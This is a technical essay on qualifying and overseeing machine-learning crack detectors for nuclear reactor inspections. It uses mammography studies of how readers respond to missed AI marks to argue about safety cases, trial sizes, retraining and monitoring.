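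Their figures also show why h₀ has to come from tests on cracks that the detector misses. Without a correct mark from the software, readers would find 75% of all the cancers in the example, but they find only 54% of the cancers that the software misses, because a larger share of those are difficult.

### What radiologists do when software misses a cancer

Comparable measurements exist for radiologists but not for nuclear inspectors. Strigini's group at City University in London drew on a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Each reader saw every set with and without software that marked suspicious areas. On average, the software made no significant difference.

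The software had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers coped with its failures. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of X-rays with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers saw the software's marks, and 19 others read the same X-rays without them.

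| Cancers in the set | Found by readers without the marks | Found by readers with the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 46% | 21% |

Readers who never saw the software's marks also did worse on the cancers that the software had missed, so some of the difficulty was common to the software and the readers. Readers who saw the marks found even fewer of these cancers, 21% compared with 46%. These rates happen to be close to the illustrative values of 0.2 and 0.4 for h₀.

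The evidence that people and software find the same cases difficult is stronger than the evidence that the software's marks made readers miss more. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group that saw the marks also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but this group may have been less willing to recall patients for further tests. Subtracting the 9 points would reduce the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers to about 16. Six of the cancers may also have been invisible on the X-rays. When those six are excluded, readers found 54% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 33% with it.

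*The message matters* also cites several experiments in which people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when it failed, they missed more than they would have unaided. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support flagged fewer examinations. Their detection rate fell from 84% to 78%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 85%. Screening programmes might accept more missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms, but that would be a poor exchange when inspecting a reactor's cooling circuit for cracks.

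*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) divides the original trial's cancers by how many unaided readers missed them. The software marked only 4 of the 15 cancers that at least half the readers missed, but 37 of the 45 easier ones. The 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy tissue found 29% of the harder cancers and 90% of the easier ones unaided. If the readers' misses were independent of the software's within each group of cancers, these readers would have found about 55% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 75% of all cancers. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper elsewhere counts 45 correctly marked cancers instead of 41.

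The software raised 44 readers' detection rate on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' rate on the harder ones by 14.5 points. These opposite effects could largely cancel out in the trial's average. The 14.5-point drop is not a reliable estimate of the harm, because it rests on about 90 decisions, with a confidence interval from 3 to 26 points, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the data. It is still a reason to test detectors on a plant's best inspectors as well as its average ones.

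Newer mammography software sometimes catches cancers that radiologists overlook. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, expert reviewers judged that radiologists had overlooked visible signs in 5 of 12 cancers that came to light between screening rounds. The AI had marked all five. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and people had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. Because the study selected cases for disagreement, it can't show how often both miss the same cancer. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* was a pilot with ten cancers. The AI did badly on two and most radiologists did badly on four, with one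 cancer in both groups. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.8 cancers, but ten cancers are far too few to tell whether they were.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of h₁ and h₀. An AI or a radiologist read each case first, and then a second reader, always a radiologist, reviewed the whole image with the first reader's marks in view. With AI and human first readers combined, the second readers upheld 303 of 316 correct findings (h₁ = 0.96) and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (h₀ = 0.38).

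The second readers added 20 cancers and lost 13, which raised the detection rate from 85.9% to 87.8%. They reduced false alarms much more, removing 193 of 394 and adding 55. The paper also describes 13 correct AI marks that second readers dismissed. The matching number suggests that these are the 13 lost cancers. If so, the second readers upheld only about 92% of correct AI marks, since the AI made roughly half of the first readings. In the illustrative calculation, that would raise the minimum m for prescreening from 0.928 to 0.978.

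Software does not necessarily make screening worse overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial is far stronger evidence than the earlier experiments of how well people and software perform together. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial supports using a detector alongside a full reading more than it supports prescreening.

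### How false flags can lower h₁

Lowering a detector's threshold raises m but produces more false flags, and the inspector may then uphold fewer of the correct ones. Suppose h₁ starts at 0.97 and a lower threshold raises m from 0.95 to 0.98. The chance of finding a crack was 0.95 × 0.97, or 0.9215, so prescreening finds more cracks only if h₁ stays above 0.9215 / 0.98, or 0.940. If h₁ falls to 0.93, the chance of finding a crack drops to 0.911.

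Even a careful inspector can become more sceptical of a detector's flags when more of them are false alarms. If a scan has one cracked window among 10,000 and the detector flags 2% of them, including the cracked one, 1 flag in 200 is correct. If it flags 13%, only 1 in 1,300 is. An inspector who reports a crack when he thinks it more likely than not would need evidence about 6.5 times as strong in the second case. A faint crack tip might convince him at the lower flag rate but not at the higher one. Plants can counter this by requiring inspectors to follow up weaker evidence, though this leads to more repeat scans.

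At the pace of EPRI's 2022 field trial, reviewing the flags for a whole lid took a little over five hours at a flag rate of 2% and would take about 34 hours at 13%. If the outage schedule does not allow for that, the inspector has to spend less time on each flag.

How much h₁ would fall in practice is unknown. Alberdi and colleagues note that the software in the British trial placed about two marks on each patient's X-rays, and suggest that readers may have learned more from the absence of a mark than from its presence. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, 304 of the AI's 420 marks were false. Measuring this effect would require changing the number of false marks while keeping everything else the same, which neither study did.

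### What happens over several inspections

In the illustrative figures, one inspection with prescreening misses 78.5 of 1,000 cracks. The number still undetected after a second inspection depends on whether it misses the same cracks. The figures in the table apply only if the cracks do not grow.

| What happens at later inspections | Missed after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crack has a fresh 92.15% chance of being found | 78.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
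| The detector always misses the same 5%, but the inspector judges each flag afresh | 78.5 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| The detector and the inspector both repeat their decisions | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Running a frozen model again on the same recording gives the same result. A new scan produces different data, because the probe's position, its contact with the metal and the noise all vary a little. A crack that scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 may therefore score 0.52 on the new scan, but one that scored 0.02 because the model never learned its type of signal will probably be missed again.

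Similarly, programmers have rerun failed programs on slightly altered input. In one experiment, according to Littlewood and colleagues, the program's chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A second scan is likewise most useful when the detector only narrowly missed the crack the first time. Scanning from another side or angle changes the data more, but it helps only if the detector was trained on such scans.

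A crack also produces different data at each inspection as it grows. The PARENT curve for human teams, used here only as an example, gives detection probabilities of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.94 for circumferential cracks at 10%, 20% and 40% of the wall thickness. If a crack is inspected at each of these depths and the chances are independent, it has about a 2% chance of being missed all three times. But each crack may instead have its own threshold depth, below which inspectors always miss it and above which they always find it. A crack missed at 40% would then have been missed at the earlier inspections, and the chance of missing it all three times would be 6%. The earlier inspections would still be worthwhile, because they would find about half the cracks at a depth of 20% or less.

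An analyst may also call a signal harmless because the last report did, as apparently happened at Palisades. Early signals may also be too weak to convince anyone. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, two AI models marked places where cancer was later diagnosed. Radiologists reviewed 26 examinations from four years before diagnosis that one of the models had marked correctly, and rated 23 as normal or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign. They gave the same ratings to 31 of 35 such examinations from two years before diagnosis.

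A correct early flag may therefore not lead to a repair, but the plant can record it and compare it with the results of the next inspection. The plant can also run each new version of the detector on recordings from earlier outages. This could reveal a crack that the old version missed every time, although a new version trained on mostly the same data will probably miss many of the same cracks.

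## What must the safety case show when a person checks the detector?

A safety case breaks one broad claim, such as "this inspection finds cracks before they become dangerous", into smaller claims that people can test, and gives evidence for each. When an inspector checks the detector's work, the main difficulty is deciding which claims depend on the software and which on the inspector. The answer depends on whether the inspector reads all the data or only what the detector flags.

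### The argument for a detector used as an extra reading

In the backup arrangement, a qualified inspector reads all the data before seeing any of the detector's flags. The plant has to show that the inspection is at least as good as it was without the detector.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can find the specified flaws unaided | Their existing qualification, with the same procedure and equipment |
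| Each inspector finishes his reading before he sees any flags | Software that withholds the flags until he submits his findings, and a time-stamped record |
| Nobody withdraws a finding because the detector did not flag it | A written rule for disagreements, and a record of every finding that changed |
| Inspectors read as carefully as before, although they know the detector will follow | Audits, reading times, and tests with planted flaws |
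| The extra flags do not take time away from the reading | The flag rate on the last outage's data, compared with the schedule |

None of these claims is about how many cracks the detector finds. If they all hold, the safety case relies on the qualified human reading, and the inspection would be no worse than before even if the detector missed every crack. The plant needs evidence about the detector's performance only if it wants credit for a better inspection, for example to justify inspecting less often.

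The hardest claim to support is that inspectors stay as careful as before. Suppose an inspector finds 90% of cracks when he works alone, but 85% when he knows a detector will follow. If the detector flags half of the cracks he missed and he confirms 97% of those flags, the total found is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 92%. If his own rate falls to 80% and the detector flags only 40% of the cracks he missed, the total is about 88%, which is worse than the 90% he would find without the detector.

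This helps explain why ENIQ wants plants to qualify even a backup detector, while EPRI's guide for utilities exempts it. The exemption is reasonable if the plant can prove that the human and the detector read the data separately. Otherwise the detector may affect the human reading, so the detector's quality matters.

If the inspector sees the flags while he reads, as in the alerts arrangement, his existing qualification no longer reflects how he works. The plant would have to show that he still finds unflagged cracks as often as he did without flags. The mammography experiments suggest that he may find fewer.

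### The argument for prescreening

In prescreening, the inspector need not look at unflagged data, so the detector alone answers for them. The safety case then needs different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The plant has specified the flaws that matter, with their sizes and positions | Operating experience, metallurgy, and calculations of how large a crack the component can tolerate |
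| The detector flags those flaws often enough | A technical justification, and a blind trial on flaws that played no part in its development |
| The plant's recordings resemble those in the trial | Checks of the probe, beam angle, gain and contact, and a comparison of the images themselves |
| The detector in use is the one that passed | Version records, and reference recordings that still produce the same scores |
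| Inspectors uphold correct flags | A trial in which most flags are harmless, as they are in a plant |
| The plant can tolerate the cracks that remain | Crack-growth calculations, inspection intervals and leak detection |

No claim in this table depends on an inspector finding a crack that the detector didn't flag. A plant could add such a claim, but it would need evidence of how often inspectors find these cracks. Without that evidence, the cautious choice is to set the chance that they find one, h₀ in the combined formula, to zero.

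Prescreening also makes it more important to specify flaws. According to ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), an inspection cannot be qualified if the plant cannot specify the types and positions of the flaws. The same limit applies to human inspection, but a person who reads a whole recording may notice something that nobody specified. A plant that adopts prescreening gives up some of that protection, and nobody has measured how much.

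### What European qualification requires

ENIQ's approach combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written file of all the evidence that an inspection can do its job. The file is necessary because test pieces can reproduce only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. It must give reasons to believe that an inspection that found the test flaws would also find the others.

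For a conventional procedure, much of this argument rests on physics. If a crack returns a strong echo at a certain angle, a somewhat larger crack of the same kind in the same place should too. This kind of reasoning does not work with a network's weights, so ENIQ expects the justification for a detector to rely more on experiments. The developer has to explain the choice of algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways, and describe the training data, including any virtual flaws. The developer should also estimate how much the results depend on the particular training data, for example by cross-validation, which involves training the model several times and leaving out a different part of the data each time.

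ENIQ calls for a qualification data set separate from the developer's training and test data. The qualification body designs and controls this set and uses it only to test the frozen model.

In a conventional qualification, open trials usually test the procedure, and blind trials test the people. For a detector, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial, which keeps the test independent of the model's development. The trial could require the detector to find every flaw at or above the target size. The human analysts still take their own blind test afterwards. Ringhals also tested the detector before the analysts, but kept an open part in the detector's test.

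In its general methodology of April 2026, ENIQ still prefers open trials for procedures, because the inspection team then has to explain each result in detail. For a detector, it makes sense to give up some of this explanation to get a test that the developer cannot prepare the model to pass. ENIQ also recommends testing people separately from procedures and equipment, to show where any weakness lies. This is especially useful for prescreening, where a crack can go unreported because the detector missed it or because a person dismissed the flag.

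Recommended Practice 13, ENIQ's guidance on machine learning, does not appear to have been updated since its first issue. In late 2025, SNETP, the nuclear technology platform that hosts ENIQ, listed only that issue in its *ENIQ reports*, and the 2026 methodology still cites it. The guidance therefore predates the first qualified use of a detector. Its eight contributors included one from Trueflaw, which later helped to develop the Ringhals detector, and one from SQC, which qualified it. This overlap may be hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a reason to want outside review.

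ENIQ (2025) also supports adjusting the depth of a qualification to the situation. The 2026 methodology lists the component's importance to safety and the technique's difficulty or novelty among the factors, and both are high for prescreening on a reactor's lid.

### Sweden and the United States

Sweden did not need a new kind of approval for the detector at Ringhals, because SQC could test the detector and the analysts together as one inspection system under the existing rules. Where regulations require qualification, ENIQ treats the qualification certificate as supporting evidence, and the regulator must still approve the system's use.

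In the United States, Appendix VIII of the ASME code requires a procedure to be able to reveal all the flaws within its scope, but allows an inspector to pass despite missing some. In EPRI's records of passed examinations, about 1 circumferential crack in 20 went unreported.

Suppose a test contains ten flaws and a candidate passes by finding at least eight. A candidate whose true detection rate is only 70% would pass 38% of the time. Passing such a test would be weak support for leaving 98% of the data to a detector, so prescreening should require a stricter standard.

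For a conventional procedure, however, 100% detection shows what the method can reveal, but not every inspector who uses it will find that much. *NRC Interest in Human Factors in Nondestructive Examinations* (Cumblidge, 2014) lists flaws that inspectors missed at the Diablo Canyon and Shearon Harris plants although the procedures could detect them. A frozen detector is more consistent than inspectors are, but a plant's recordings may still differ from those in the trial.

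American rules for detectors are still developing. For the January 2026 meeting on the qualification protocol and other topics, the NRC scheduled a talk on its view of machine learning in these examinations. PNNL thinks detectors for reactor lids are nearly able to pass performance demonstration tests.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. An NRC working group has discussed nine options for guidance, including a simple desk guide and a formal regulatory guide. Hall and Bales (2025), in *NRC and Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to be used in regulated activities soon. But neither ASME nor the NRC had apparently issued a specific rule on assisted analysis by autumn 2026.

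### What three regulators wrote in 2024

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, classifies AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does on its own. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, it also distinguishes systems by whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time before acting on it. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and it does not discuss detectors for ultrasonic data.

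A prescreening detector belongs partly in both groups. An inspector can verify a flag in minutes by looking at the signal, but has to read all the unflagged data to verify that they contain no cracks, which takes the time prescreening was meant to save. Checking the flags therefore verifies only a small part of the detector's output.

The regulators' remedy is to use several independent layers of protection and, where possible, simple technology. For example, a plant could add a conventional program that sends every gap in the lateral wave to an inspector, whatever score the detector gives it. This would catch some inner-surface cracks that the detector missed. It would also flag many places where the probe had only lost contact, so the plant would have to allow time for inspectors to check them.

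### How many flaws a trial needs

If a detector's true detection rate is p, its chance of finding n independent flaws without a miss is pⁿ. To support a rate of at least p with 95% confidence, a trial without misses has to be large enough that a detector at exactly that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

For p = 0.90, this gives 28.4, or 29 flaws in practice. A single miss raises the required number considerably.

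| Detection rate to support | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A test that allows no misses is also hard for a good detector to pass. A detector with half the permitted miss rate, such as one that finds 95% of flaws in a test meant to show 90%, would pass only about 22% of the time. With a tenth of the permitted miss rate, it would pass about 74% of the time. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to lower the threshold for flagging, and a program that flagged everything would always pass. Qualification for prescreening therefore needs a limit on false flags as well as a detection requirement.

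The trial's flaws must be distinct and must represent those the inspection is meant to find. A thousand images made from three cracks test the detector on little more than three cracks. Mixing flaw types also weakens the evidence for each type. If a trial contains 29 flaws and only ten are axial, detecting every flaw supports a 90% detection rate for the mixture but only 74% for axial flaws. To support 90% for each of three types, the trial would need 29 flaws of each, or 87 in total.

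Test pieces with that many realistic flaws are expensive, and ENIQ accepts that a purely statistical demonstration is not always practical. It relies partly on "worst case" flaws, chosen because they are hard to find. If a detector finds all of these, it will probably do at least as well on ordinary flaws. But this works only if the testers know which flaws are hard for a network to find, and these may differ from the flaws that are hard for a person to find.

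The figures in the table apply to the detector alone. In prescreening, if the safety case takes no credit for cracks the detector fails to flag, the chance of finding a crack is m × h₁, where m is the proportion of cracks the detector flags and h₁ is the proportion of correct flags the inspector upholds. If separate trials support a lower bound of 95% for each rate, with 95% confidence, the lower bound for the product is just over 90%. The guaranteed confidence in that result falls to at least 90%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

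Testers could instead score the final result, counting a flaw as found only if the detector flags it and the inspector reports it. Finding 29 out of 29 flaws would support a 90% detection rate for the whole process. Ten inspectors reviewing the same 29 flaws would not produce 290 independent results. The trial would show how inspectors differ, but the number of distinct flaws would still limit what it could prove about the detector.

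A trial may also overstate h₁. Test pieces contain many flaws, so a candidate expects a good share of the flags to be correct, whereas nearly all flags in a plant are harmless. Testers could make the trial more realistic by mixing the flagged flaws with several hundred harmless flags from earlier outages.

The three regulators write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is consistent with the calculations above, because a blind trial only puts an upper limit on how often the detector misses flaws like those in the trial. It cannot give the probability that the next outage will produce recordings unlike those in the trial, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the two sets of recordings match.

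### The check that the trial cannot measure

At Ringhals, the detector had to flag every flaw before the analysts took their test. This rule is sensible for prescreening because a detector that misses a flaw is rejected before anyone relies on it, but it leaves the human check on unflagged data untested. If the detector flags all 100 flaws in a trial, the trial can show how often inspectors uphold correct flags, but not how often they would find a crack the detector missed.

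This gap is easy to overlook when a qualified person is formally in charge. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which covers several industries including marine and offshore, leaves responsibility for the outcome of an inspection with qualified people. This establishes who is accountable for a missed crack, but it is not evidence that the person would have found it.

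The three regulators warn that a complacent person is no longer an effective backup. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same problem in regulatory review.

To measure how often inspectors catch flaws that the detector misses, testers need a sample of such flaws, and a good detector misses few. At a detection rate of 95%, testers would need about 400 flaws to get 20 misses. They could instead hide some of the detector's correct flags. That would show whether inspectors neglect unflagged data, but the detector can find these flaws, and they may also be easier for people to find. The test would therefore probably overstate how often inspectors catch real misses.

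A better test might raise the detector's threshold for the trial. If the detector then flagged only 70% of the flaws, it would miss about 20 of 67. These would be the flaws with the lowest scores, so they should resemble the cracks the detector would miss in a plant more closely than randomly chosen flaws would. The higher threshold would also remove many false alarms, which the testers would have to restore so that the data looked normal to the inspectors.

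Suppose the safety case assumes that inspectors find at least half of the cracks the detector misses. If 20 different inspectors each read one unflagged flaw, at least 15 would have to find it to support the assumption with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 38%, as it was for second readers in the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, only about eight would find it.

The inspectors would also have to work as they do in the plant. If the procedure lets them skip unflagged data, the test must too. They should work shifts of normal length and see mostly sound metal. If they know the test contains many cracks the detector missed, they will search more carefully than usual. The test would be expensive, and a plant could reasonably decide not to run it. Its safety case should then claim no benefit from inspectors catching cracks the detector misses.

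### Retraining and other changes

Under ENIQ's methodology, a certificate for a procedure or equipment can remain valid indefinitely, but the plant should submit any technical change to the qualification body. Retraining a detector is such a change, even if it is done only to remove harmless flags, as in EPRI's 2022 field trial. So is a new threshold or a different way of cropping the images. Before each inspection, the plant can run the detector on a fixed set of recordings and confirm that the scores match those on file.

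A new version of the detector can have the same detection rate as the old one yet miss cracks that an earlier safety case counted as found, for example if it finds three flaws that the old one missed but misses three that the old one found. The qualification body should therefore compare the versions flaw by flaw. In PNNL's tests, the newer version of Box found every flaw that the older one found and three more. This could be due to chance, because if two equally good versions differ on three flaws, the newer one will find all three 1 time in 8.

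Repeated testing also weakens a blind trial. A detector that finds 90% of flaws has about a 5% chance of passing a test on 29 flaws without a miss. If a developer submitted ten such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 38%. The qualification body can counter this by limiting the number of attempts or using new flaws.

ENIQ's rules already prohibit using practice pieces in later blind trials. They also forbid candidates from taking away data from a blind trial and call for particular care with equipment that has electronic memory. The computer that runs a detector has such memory, and a developer could train the detector's next version on any blind-trial data stored there.

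A frozen detector can also become outdated because the plant changes. Crews buy new probes, components age, and new kinds of crack can appear. The regulators' 2024 paper uses the term "data drift" for a growing difference between training data and current data. It also warns about transferring a model from one type of metal weld to another, which would require new evidence even if the software stayed the same.

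### Monitoring and overruled flags

Routine inspections provide little evidence of whether a detector still finds cracks. If one lid inspection in ten included a crack, it would take about 290 inspections to collect 29 cracks, and someone would have to find each one independently of the detector. Monitoring therefore has to combine less direct evidence, such as reference recordings, planted flaws and samples read without the detector. It should also track how often the detector flags possible cracks, but an alarm triggered only by a rise in that rate would miss a detector that had stopped flagging cracks.

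Plants should also record every flag that an inspector overrules, along with the image, the detector's version and score, and the inspector's reason. The analysts' notes in EPRI's 2022 field trial showed that this need not take long.

If a crack turns up later, the record shows whether the detector missed it or a person wrongly dismissed the flag. Retraining the detector might help in the first case but not in the second. Analysts can also use the record to see whether a signal has grown over several outages.

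The rules for dismissing a flag need as much attention as the detector. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not fully describe its decision steps, because the result could depend too much on the expert's experience. An instruction to dismiss a flag that "looks like geometry" would probably fail this test. A better instruction would list the features that distinguish a weld-edge echo from a crack echo and require a second opinion when some are absent.

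The record alone cannot measure h₁, because an inspector who has dismissed every flag for three outages may have been right each time. Planted flaws would better indicate whether he would uphold a flag on a real crack.

### Keeping people able to read without the detector

A plant may commit in its safety case to having inspectors go back to reading all the data if the detector fails or the recordings fall outside its qualified range. It must then show that it still has enough people who can do this. For a lid with 78 penetrations, four analysts would each need about 29 hours of reading time, compared with little more than an hour to review the detector's flags at the pace of EPRI's trial.

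Current certification may not reveal an inspector's loss of skill. ENIQ recommends time-limited certificates for inspectors but allows renewal if documents show that they have continued to do the qualified inspection satisfactorily. An inspector could meet this condition by reviewing the detector's flags for years without reading a complete recording.

ASNT's *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm*, published in July 2026, notes that certification assumes the technician is the main interpreter of the data, but software now comes between the data and the decision. The regulators' 2024 paper also suggests maintaining a minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI supports.

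If unaided reading is part of the safety case, inspectors should periodically requalify without the detector. If the plant would instead postpone the inspection or bring in outside analysts, the safety case should include that plan and show that it is feasible during an outage.

### Is it enough that inspection is one barrier among several?

Critics can object that such a safety case counts human oversight as protection without measuring it. In prescreening, a qualified inspector may have looked at only 2% of the data, even though the inspector's signature looks like a second check on the whole component.

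Defenders can reply that no single inspection has to find every crack, because design margin, leak detection and later inspections also protect the plant. The critics may also be asking more of the new method than of human inspection, since nobody has measured precisely how often inspectors find cracks in plants.

The reply is a good reason to tolerate some missed cracks and to compare prescreening with real human performance instead of perfection, but it does not justify counting an unmeasured human check as another barrier. If the remaining barriers are sufficient, the plant can show this with h₀ set to zero. If they are sufficient only when inspectors catch some of the detector's misses, the safety case depends on a value of h₀ that nobody has measured.

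The barriers also become less independent if many plants use the same detector. Suppose five lids develop the same unfamiliar kind of crack, and each inspection team independently has an even chance of finding it. The chance that all five teams miss it is 1 in 32, and the first team to find it can warn the others. But if all five plants prescreen with the same frozen model, and it cannot recognise the crack, all five may miss it. The regulators' 2024 paper warns of such common-cause failures where several reactor sites share an AI system. A safety case for one plant should therefore cover what happens if the same detector fails everywhere, and whether at least some plants still have people reading all the data.
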